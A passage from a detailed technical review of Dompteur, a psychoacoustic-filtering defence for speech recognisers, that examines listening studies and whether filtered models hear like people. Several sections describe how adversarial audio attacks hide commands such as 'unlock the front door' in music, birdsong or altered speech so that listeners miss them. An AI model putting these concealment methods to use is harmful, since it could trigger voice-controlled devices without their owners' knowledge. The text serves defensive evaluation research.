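For attacks through a loudspeaker, Eisenhofer and colleagues suspect that the distortion would have to be much higher, and that a smaller margin might then be enough. This is plausible. If a component exceeds the cut-off by 2 dB and the loudspeaker weakens that frequency by 3 dB, the filter deletes it, so the attacker has to exceed the cut-off by more. Background noise in the room also raises the thresholds. But whether a smaller margin is enough still depends on how strong the attack is, and at 3 dB the digital attack worked on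 every recording. Only a test in real rooms could show how often it would still work.

No attack on Dompteur itself appears to have been published since 2021, though its code and trained models are public and research on attacking speech recognisers has continued. *KENKU* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2023), for example, presents a black-box method. The lack of a published attack on Dompteur may only mean that few people have tried.

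## What listeners notice

Making an attack audible reduces its danger only if someone hears it, realises something is wrong and can still respond.

Suppose an attacker hides the command "unlock the front door" in a recording of birdsong. The attack is inaudible if a listener can't tell the altered recording from the original, even when comparing the two, and audible if the listener hears a difference, such as a faint hiss. It is suspicious if the listener thinks somebody may have tampered with the recording, and intelligible if the listener can make out the command. An audible attack may not be suspicious, since old radios also hiss. Even an intelligible command may not seem suspicious if a character in a television drama says it.

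Dompteur's filter can at best ensure that an attack is audible. Eisenhofer and colleagues ultimately want to force attackers to change a recording so much that listeners understand the hidden command, but they leave this to future work.

### Hearing a sound without understanding it

Even plain speech can be audible without being intelligible. In an experiment from *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026), 16 people rated videos with a quiet extra voice mixed in. The voice was meant to mislead Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that answers questions about videos:

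| Volume of the added voice | Listeners noticed it | Listeners understood every word | Attack success on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| muted | – | – | 18.3% |
| 0.05 | 22.7% | 0% | 21.9% |
| 0.25 | 69.6% | 4.3% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 100% | 82.6% | 54.7% |

At a volume of 0.25, people usually noticed the voice but rarely understood all of it. An adversarial perturbation doesn't have to resemble speech, so it can be even harder to understand.

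*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) reports a test of three of the four properties in turn. For each of six attacks, 25 people listened three times. After the first playback, the researchers asked whether anything sounded abnormal. They then said that the recording contained a voice and asked for any words people had heard. Finally, they offered eight phrases to choose from. For five of the six attacks, only one or two people picked the right phrase, fewer than the roughly three expected from guessing.

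Ettenhofer and colleagues also asked people to transcribe what they heard. Their listeners had rated most of the masked attacks as not clean, but they almost never heard any of the target words. Two people noticed extra words in one version of the attack but couldn't identify them. One described the sound as a kind of echo.

If an attacker has to make audible changes, people may hear them only as noise. Whether hearing the noise protects them depends on how they react to it.

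### The listening test for Dompteur

Eisenhofer and colleagues recruited 355 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They used a MUSHRA test (Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor), a common way to compare audio quality. Participants hear several versions of a recording and rate each from 0 (bad) to 100 (excellent). As controls, the versions include the unaltered original (the reference), which should get the highest rating, and a deliberately degraded version (the anchor), which should get the lowest.

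Each person rated six sets of six sounds, two sets each for speech, music and birdsong. Besides the reference and the anchor, each set contained a hidden attack on unmodified Kaldi and attacks on Dompteur at Φ = 0, 6 and 12. To make the anchor, Eisenhofer and colleagues mixed the noise from three attacks in equal parts and added it to the original, loud enough that the anchor's SNRseg was at least 6 dB below that of every attack in the set. They excluded anyone who couldn't tell the anchor from the reference.

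Their main result comes from an analysis of variance. This method compares the differences between the average ratings of the six kinds of sound with the spread of ratings within each kind. They report F(5, 12780) = 8335.6, with p < 0.001. From F, one can calculate η², the share of the variation in ratings that the kind of sound accounts for:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{5F}{5F + 12780} \approx 0.765$$

Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that Dompteur forces perturbations into the audible range. However, their calculation of η² includes the clean reference and the anchor, which are bound to get very different ratings. If the reference averaged 95 points, the anchor 5 and each of the four attacks 50, with a standard deviation of 15 within each kind, η² would be 0.75. That is almost the same as the published value, even though listeners would have rated the hidden attack on Kaldi no better than the attacks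 on Dompteur.

A second analysis rules out this invented case, at least for speech and music. Eisenhofer and colleagues ran regressions that represented the kind of sound as a single number, and these explained about 82% of the variation in ratings for speech, 76% for music and 69% for birdsong. Assuming they numbered the six kinds from 1 to 6, that number could have explained at most about 71% if the four attacks had all received the same average rating. Some attacks must therefore have sounded worse than others.

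It is harder to say which sounds listeners rated differently, because Eisenhofer and colleagues show the ratings for each kind of sound only in a chart, which covers the participants who used loudspeakers. They don't state the averages or report a separate test between any two attacks. The published statistics don't show how far apart listeners rated the hidden attack on Kaldi and the attack at Φ = 0, which is the comparison that matters most for the original idea.

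The choice of recordings favoured the attacker. Eisenhofer and colleagues considered only recordings with a successful attack on all four systems, and picked those with the cleanest attacks at Φ = 12. Attacks at that margin had worked on only two speech recordings, three pieces of music and five recordings of birds. If the test used recordings from that experiment, it included both successful attacks on speech, where the perturbation was so much stronger than the carrier that few attentive listeners could miss it. The chosen recordings were probably easier to attack than most, so their attacks at Φ = 0 may also have been quieter than usual.

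Differences were easy to hear in the MUSHRA test by Eisenhofer and colleagues because participants knew they were judging sound quality and could compare each attack with the original. A victim hears only one version, usually while doing something else. Qin and colleagues found in their listening test that people have more trouble detecting masked attacks without the original. A low MUSHRA rating therefore doesn't show that someone would notice an attack without that comparison. Eisenhofer and colleagues also didn't ask participants whether any of the sounds seemed like an attack or contained words.

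Measurements in decibels can't replace asking listeners what they hear. *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples* presents recordings with perturbations that people easily detect, even though the perturbations meet the usual standard of being at least 32 dB below the original. For one perturbation that the usual measure puts at exactly −32 dB, the study's own measure gives −7 dB.

### When noise seems normal

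Some studies measure suspicion more directly. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) covers speaker identification rather than speech recognition, but its listening test applies to both. The researchers object to asking whether a recording is clean or noisy, because ordinary recordings often contain noise and a perfectly clean song would be a strange input to a voice application. They call an attack surreptitious only if it is also a plausible input.

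They therefore asked listeners to rate each recording as normal, abnormal or unsure. After a training phase meant to make them more like experts, each listener rated 30 recordings. The researchers kept the answers of 119 people. Listeners rated an attack masked by a song as abnormal 93.7% of the time. Although the song might hide the perturbation, the song itself was out of place. Listeners also rated unattacked noisy recordings as abnormal 46.22% of the time, so anyone who treated noise as a sign of an attack would raise many false alarms.

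People may also hear an attack without suspecting anything. *PhantomSound* (2023) describes an attack that plays a short, speech-like sound while the victim gives a command, for example to change "turn right" into "turn left". In a test with 20 volunteers, most heard the added sound at short range, but fewer than half found it abnormal.

*GhostPrefix* (2026) tests listeners in a situation closer to a victim's. The researchers mixed their attack sounds with traffic noise, alarms, notification tones and door knocks, and told 20 listeners that all the clips were normal recordings of everyday sounds. The listeners rated how natural and how unusual each clip was. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) goes further and collects 600 judgments from people during live interactions. It sorts sounds into those people can't hear, those they can hear but hardly understand, and those whose meaning they are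 likely to confuse. Either design would suit Dompteur better than a quality rating, but nobody appears to have tested attacks on Dompteur this way.

### Commands covered by music

An attacker can also choose the carrier to suit the command. Xu, Zhu and Yang (2022), in *Disappeared Command*, started from silence and optimised a sound until their recogniser transcribed it as a short Chinese command. A program then searched for music to cover it, trying notes with different pitches, instruments, lengths and positions and comparing their masking thresholds. It kept the best combination that still produced the command. Piano notes covered the commands best.

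They tested the results on commercial speech recognition services from iFlytek, Tencent and Baidu, whose networks they couldn't inspect. They also played them to ten volunteers, who wore headphones and could adjust the volume. The volunteers knew only that they should report what they heard:

| | Without music | With music |
|---|---|---|
| Target characters transcribed, digital file | 81.57% | 69.27% |
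| Target characters transcribed, through a loudspeaker | 74.95% | 60.64% |
| Volunteers who identified the command, first hearing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Volunteers who identified the command, second hearing | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

With music, most volunteers reported only ordinary instruments. A few felt that the recording contained information but couldn't say what. Ten people are a small sample. Even if a quarter of all listeners could identify the commands, all ten would fail about one time in 18. Xu and colleagues also found that researchers who often hear such attacks can recognise them without much difficulty, and that people became more aware of the hidden content with each playback. Someone watching a video, however, would usually hear the command only once.

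A psychoacoustic filter would delete only the parts of the command that the music masked, not parts the volunteers missed because the music distracted them. Masking and distraction probably both played a part. Xu and colleagues report that the music took up nearly all of the volunteers' attention. Even without music, nobody identified the command on the first hearing. A filter at Φ = 0 might therefore remove some of a command covered by music but leave enough for the recogniser to understand, though Xu and colleagues didn't test one.

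### Altered speech that people accept

The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* doesn't add a separate noise for people to notice. It changes a description of the speech and then generates new audio from it:

$$x' = V(E(x) + \delta)$$

The encoder E is a network that turns the recording x into features that represent speech sounds. The perturbation δ changes these features by up to 10% of their overall size. The vocoder V, another network, turns the changed features back into sound. While computing δ, the attacker also penalises changes that make the speech jittery or add too much energy at high frequencies.

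Altering the recordings raised the word error rate (WER) of a small version of Whisper from 4.75% to 75.43%, measured against the correct transcripts. Ten volunteers transcribed the altered speech with a WER of 5.47%. They each compared 100 pairs of original and altered recordings, and judged 86% indistinguishable. When they heard another 100 altered recordings without the originals, they found no significant distortion in 92%.

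The study reports no control in which people compared two identical recordings. Qin and colleagues did include one, and their participants judged identical copies to be the same only 85% of the time. The two tests had different listeners and instructions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the study's 86% may be close to the best score any attack could achieve.

These results count against the assumption that people will notice whatever the filter lets through. When the vocoder rebuilds the speech, it slightly changes the loud parts, which a filter would keep, yet the volunteers rarely noticed the difference.

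The attack is untargeted, so it can ruin a transcript but can't make a device unlock a door. The researchers call for larger listening tests in more varied surroundings.

### When nobody is listening

In a scenario from Ruhr University Bochum, an attacker uses a song on the radio to hide a command that orders a product or takes control of a home. If the residents have gone out and left the radio on, nobody is there to notice how noisy the song is, and a microphone still picks it up. An attacker who knew the house was empty wouldn't need an adversarial example, because a recording of someone speaking the command would work just as well.

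A broadcast or an online video can reach many homes at once. Xu and colleagues describe a command hidden in a video that viewers play near their smart devices and share with others. Some viewers will play it in the background or leave the room. Even if most viewers noticed the noise, the attack could succeed in the remaining homes.

Often nobody hears the audio, because software can caption an uploaded video or transcribe a recorded call without anyone playing the file. Audible noise could still help someone who investigates later, if the recording still exists and they have a reason to check it.

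Someone in the room who becomes suspicious may still be too late, because they have to connect the noise with the device, find out what the device did and reverse it. They can cancel an unwanted order the next day, but a front door may already be unlocked by the time the song ends.

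## Whether filtered models rely on what people hear

Eisenhofer and colleagues also claim that training on filtered speech brings a recogniser closer to human hearing. If it worked like a human listener, it would output "unlock the front door" only for recordings in which people hear those words. An attacker would then have to make the command intelligible to people, not just add audible noise.

### From images to sound

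The idea comes from research on images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that image classifiers use what they called non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the correct label well but are unrecognisable to people and easily disrupted by small changes. A person might recognise a cat by its paws, while a classifier might also use a faint texture common in photographs of cats.

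To test this, the researchers altered images so that a classifier mistook them for another class, then labelled them as that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat" even though only the attacker's faint changes matched that label. Networks trained on these images still classified ordinary photographs well, so the faint changes must contain real information about the classes. In the opposite experiment, the training images contained only robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) explains that ordinary training on these images was enough to make a network robust. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), it also made the network less accurate.

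Eisenhofer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to speech, with inaudible sound in place of the faint patterns. But inaudible sound isn't equivalent to non-robust features, which are patterns that an attack can easily disrupt. Dompteur's filter selects sound by audibility, and an audible cue can still be easy to disrupt. The results also differ, since changing the training images made classifiers more robust, while Pizarro and colleagues found no measurable protection from filtering only the training audio.

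Some attacks may not use predictive patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" because they exploit blind spots in one network's weights. If image attacks exploit patterns that many networks learn, that would explain why an attack on one image classifier often works on another. But *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, reports that most attempts to transfer audio attacks computed by gradient descent had failed. These failures fit bugs better than shared patterns, so the explanation for images may not apply to sound.

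The closest equivalent of the experiment with mislabelled images would be training a recogniser only on the sound that the filter deletes. If it could still transcribe words, that would show that inaudible sound contains useful information. Eisenhofer and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

### The swap test

They did test each recogniser on both filtered and unfiltered speech. The filter had a margin of Φ = 0, and they switched it off in Dompteur for the unfiltered speech. The table gives the WER against the true text, with the number of errors in 5,643 words:

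| Recogniser | Unfiltered speech | Filtered speech |
|---|---|---|
| unmodified Kaldi | 5.90% (333) | 8.74% (493) |
| Dompteur without band-pass filter | 6.20% (350) | 6.50% (367) |
| Dompteur with band-pass filter | 6.33% (357) | 6.10% (344) |

(Their text says that the recordings came from the training set, but the error rates match those for the 333 test sentences.)

Unmodified Kaldi made 160 more errors when the filter removed inaudible sound. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that Kaldi relies heavily on this sound. Dompteur's error rate changed little in either version, which they take as evidence that it uses only audible sound.

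### Lost information or unfamiliar gaps

Kaldi's extra errors might also come from the gaps the filter leaves in the spectrum, which become extreme values when the software takes logarithms. Suppose a faint component has an energy of 100 and a loud one 1,000,000, so their logarithms are 2 and 6. If the filter deletes the faint component and the software replaces the zero with 0.0001, its logarithm becomes −4. Kaldi's training data may not have included such values, so Kaldi could make mistakes even if the deleted sound contained no information about the words.

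In *Adding controlled amount of noise to improve recognition*, Nouza, Cerva and Silovsky (2013) studied gaps of this kind in speech, left by mp3 compression or by software meant to clean up recordings. The gaps changed the distribution of the features and made recognition worse. Adding a controlled amount of noise covered the gaps and significantly improved recognition of highly compressed speech. Since noise can't restore lost speech, the gaps themselves must have caused some of the errors.

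Results from retraining support the same conclusion. The retrained network, Dompteur without a band-pass filter, made 367 errors on filtered speech, 126 fewer than unmodified Kaldi made on the same speech. Retraining can't restore the sound that the filter removed, so a recogniser can avoid most of the 160 extra errors without it. The original Kaldi may still have used some faint cues in that sound, and the retrained network may have learned to use others instead.

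To help separate the explanations, an experimenter could fill the gaps with random noise just below the hearing threshold and run unmodified Kaldi on the result. If most of the extra errors disappeared, unfamiliar gaps would be the main cause. Eisenhofer and colleagues don't report this test.

### What ignoring a sound would look like

Apart from small effects such as rounding, a network that ignored inaudible sound would produce the same transcription, and so the same number of errors, with or without it. But unfiltered speech added 13 errors in the version with the band-pass filter and removed 17 in the version without it. Differences between training runs can't explain these changes, because no run of a network that ignored the sound would show them.

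Chance could explain why one version improved. Suppose that b errors disappear and c new ones appear, so that b − c = 17. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, the net change would usually stay within

$$1.96\sqrt{b+c}.$$

At least 76 errors must have changed for 17 to lie within this range. If fewer changed, the improvement was probably real and the network benefited from sound that the filter normally removes. If 76 or more changed, the improvement could be luck, but the network was responding to that sound in many places. Errors often come in clusters, which would lower the threshold of 76. Even so, neither case fits a network that ignores the sound.

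The improvement could come from restoring faint but audible speech, which the filter may delete along with inaudible sound. This speech could help the network even though it trained without it.

WER can also stay the same when a recogniser's output changes, for example if it makes ten mistakes on filtered speech and ten different ones on unfiltered speech. Comparing the two transcriptions directly would be a better test.

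Even two identical transcriptions would say little about attacks, because the inaudible sound in ordinary speech isn't designed to mislead a recogniser.

### Needing, ignoring and using sound

The comparison with human hearing consists of three claims: the recogniser can work without inaudible sound, inaudible sound doesn't affect its output, and it uses audible sound as people do.

The recogniser doesn't seem to need inaudible sound, at least for clearly read sentences. With both filters and Φ = 0, Dompteur was almost as accurate as unmodified Kaldi.

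The complete system can't respond to inaudible sound that its filter deletes. But the filter would delete that sound for any network, so this doesn't show that the network itself has learned to ignore it. The swap test, which bypasses the filter, suggests that the network still responds to some of the deleted sound.

The swap test can't show whether Dompteur uses audible sound as people do, because it changes only the sound that the filter classifies as inaudible. The adaptive attacks are more informative. At Φ = 0, the network transcribed all 50 attacked recordings as "send secret financial report", using sound that had passed the filter. If the network used that sound as people do, a person listening to the same recordings would make out that sentence too.

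Nobody appears to have asked listeners to transcribe the attacks on Dompteur, and Eisenhofer and colleagues don't claim that people can understand them. In listening tests by Schönherr and colleagues and by Ettenhofer and colleagues, people almost never recognised the hidden words in attacks on other recognisers. If the same is true of attacks on Dompteur, it transcribes different words from the ones its users hear in the same audible sound.

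*Beyond Waveform Robustness* found that people understood the altered speech almost perfectly, while a small version of Whisper, an ordinary recogniser, got most of the words wrong.

Dompteur resisted most attacks only with a margin of Φ = 12 dB or more, where it receives less sound than people hear. Raising the margin from 0 to 12 dB better protects the recogniser by making its input less like what people hear. The swap test covers only Φ = 0, so it doesn't apply to the setting Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend.

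### Speech above 5,000 Hz

Dompteur's band-pass filter also removes sound that people can use. Eisenhofer and colleagues support their range of 300 to 5,000 Hz for the human voice by citing a 2014 review, *The perceptual significance of high-frequency energy in the human voice*. But in that review, Monson, Hunter and colleagues argue that researchers have wrongly neglected the higher frequencies. Voices produce sound up to and beyond 20,000 Hz. Early telephone researchers concentrated on lower frequencies because they were enough for conversation and the equipment handled higher ones poorly.

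In one experiment in the review, three listeners heard a woman's spoken syllables with everything between 800 Hz and a higher limit removed. They identified 44% of the consonants from the sound below 800 Hz alone, and 75% when they could also hear the sound above 8,000 Hz. In another, children who heard new words only up to 4,000 Hz needed three times as many repetitions to learn them as children who heard them up to 9,000 Hz.

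*Gender and vocal production mode discrimination using the high frequencies* (Monson, Lotto and Story, 2014) found that people could identify excerpts from "The Star-Spangled Banner" from high-frequency sound alone. The song's words are famous, which probably made the task easier.

Even so, people don't seem to need high frequencies to follow clear speech. Monson and colleagues also describe early tests in which listeners understood about 95% of speech limited to frequencies below 4,000 Hz. The higher frequencies often repeat information found in the lower ones, which may be why removing them hardly affected Kaldi. They could matter more when noise covers the lower frequencies.

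Dompteur removes sound above 7,000 Hz, which keeps much of the range up to 8,000 Hz that the review discusses. Its recordings are sampled 16,000 times a second and contain nothing above 8,000 Hz, so this limit removes only a small part of their spectrum. But people can hear and use sound between 7,000 and 8,000 Hz, so the limit is a choice about what the recogniser needs rather than a result of how people hear.

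### Finding the important parts of a word

A more direct test would compare the parts of a recording that people and recognisers use. Trinh and Mandel did this with "bubble noise" in *Directly comparing the listening strategies of humans and machines*. They covered speech with noise 24 dB stronger than the voice, enough to make the words unintelligible, then reduced the noise in randomly placed ovals. Each oval, or bubble, briefly uncovers some frequencies. If people tend to recognise "two" when a bubble uncovers its first consonant, that consonant is probably important to them.

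For each time-frequency component, they calculated the correlation between its audibility and a correct answer:

$$c = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{s}\sqrt{\frac{n_1 n_0}{(n_1+n_0)^2}}$$

Audibility runs from 0 (full noise) to 1 (no noise). Its average is m₁ over the n₁ recordings that the listener identified correctly and m₀ over the n₀ others, and its standard deviation over all the recordings is s. Suppose a listener correctly identifies 200 of 400 noisy recordings, and a component's audibility averages 0.4 in those and 0.3 in the rest. If s = 0.3, the correlation is about 0.17, which is significant at the 1% level that Trinh and Mandel used. If both averages were 0.3, the correlation would be zero.

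Trinh and Mandel had four people listen to about 3,200 noisy recordings and choose which of eight similar sentences, such as "Bin red in E two again", each one contained. They gave the same task to two Kaldi recognisers, an older type without a neural network and a hybrid with one. The recognisers needed much milder noise than the people did to get about half the answers right.

People used the burst at the start of "two" and the hiss at the start of "six", but the older recogniser often depended on regions with little speech energy. For "zero", it used a faint region between 4,000 and 8,000 Hz, while people used a strong one below 1,000 Hz. Mandel (2016) had earlier found that people hear parts of the speech during dips in the noise, whereas a recogniser of the older type succeeded only when the overall pattern of the noisy recording matched that of the speech.

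The neural network used regions of sound closer to those people use. Both used the region below 1,000 Hz for "six", but the network missed a sudden onset above 3,000 Hz that helped people recognise "two". When the network had to choose among all 64,000 sentences that the collection's grammar allows, many faint regions between 4,000 and 8,000 Hz also appeared important. One of these, for "six", came before the sentence started. Some of these regions may be false alarms, because a test at the 1% level will flag some of the many components by chance.

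A psychoacoustic filter might stop a recogniser from using faint regions of the audio, but it can't make the recogniser use the onset of "two", which is audible and already in the input. The recogniser and human listeners can therefore still rely on different parts of the sound after filtering.

The strength of a sound is also an imperfect guide to its importance. In *Large scale evaluation of importance maps in automatic speech recognition*, Trinh and Mandel (2020) used bubble noise to find the important parts of words, making 1,000 noisy versions of each of 100 sentences from meetings. They tested the results by covering the rest of each word with noise. When the noise covered the least important 89% of the speech energy, Kaldi recognised 29% of the words if importance was judged by bubble noise and 22% if it was judged by strength. It could recognise "actually" from a region between 400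 and 3,200 Hz where the original recording had little energy.

Neither study included Dompteur. Comparing the regions important to Dompteur, unmodified Kaldi and people on the same sentences would show whether filtering brings the model's regions closer to people's.

### Different sounds, same response

Hidden attacks exploit differences that a recogniser responds to but people don't hear. A recogniser can also fail to distinguish sounds that people easily tell apart. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) developed a test for this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

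A neural network processes sound in stages, each of which produces a set of numbers. Feather and colleagues recorded the numbers that one stage produced for a spoken word. They started from random noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same numbers at that stage. They call the result a model metamer. Later stages respond to the metamer almost as they do to the original recording, so the network identifies the same word. If people process speech in a similar way, they should recognise the word too.

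Twenty people listened to metamers from two networks trained to recognise words, and chose the word they heard in each one from a list of 793. They recognised far fewer metamers from the networks' late stages than from the early ones. Many of the late-stage metamers sounded like noise, although the networks still identified them as the original words.

This matters for Dompteur because both networks had a first step that imitates the inner ear, and that step didn't make the later stages respond as people do. Unlike Dompteur's filter, though, it doesn't delete masked sound.

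Adversarial training generally made the metamers easier for people to recognise, particularly when the perturbations came after the step that imitates the ear. Training on random perturbations of the same size didn't have this benefit. Even after adversarial training, many metamers from late model stages remained unrecognisable.

More robust networks didn't always process sound more like people do. Across 17 versions of the audio networks, robustness correlated with the recognisability of metamers (0.63), but mostly because networks with adversarial training differed from those without it. Among those with adversarial training, Feather and colleagues saw no clear relationship. Dompteur's resistance to attacks is therefore weak evidence that it processes speech as people do. Researchers could test this directly with metamers, but nobody appears to have made any for Dompteur.

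### Similarities without a hearing filter

Recognisers can rely on some of the same cues as people without a psychoacoustic filter. *Echoes of Phonetics* (2025) examines which parts of the sound most affect the output of a recogniser with a Conformer encoder. For vowels, these include the first two formants, the bands of strong frequencies that help people tell one vowel from another. For sounds such as "s", they include the peaks of the hiss. So if a filtered model such as Dompteur relies on audible cues, the filtering isn't necessarily the reason, and a study of Dompteur would need an unfiltered model for comparison.

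Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026) trained a network to follow one speaker among several. They didn't train it to imitate people, but it succeeded in many of the same situations as people and tended to fail where people failed. The similarity came from learning a task that people also have to solve.

Columbia University's *Human brain and AI speech recognition decode speech in similar step-by-step stages* describes a study that compared speech recognition networks with recordings from the auditory cortex of 15 epilepsy patients as they listened to half an hour of stories. The networks and the patients' brains processed speech in a similar order, but this doesn't show that they used the same cues.

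Timing is one cue that people and speech recognisers can use differently. *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026) reports that, for easily confused words, changing the speaking rate in a particular pattern helped people listening in a second language but barely helped Whisper. Slowing the speech throughout helped Whisper most, lowering its WER on the difficult words from 21.4% to 16.4%. Changes in speaking rate are audible, and a psychoacoustic filter doesn't determine how a recogniser uses them.
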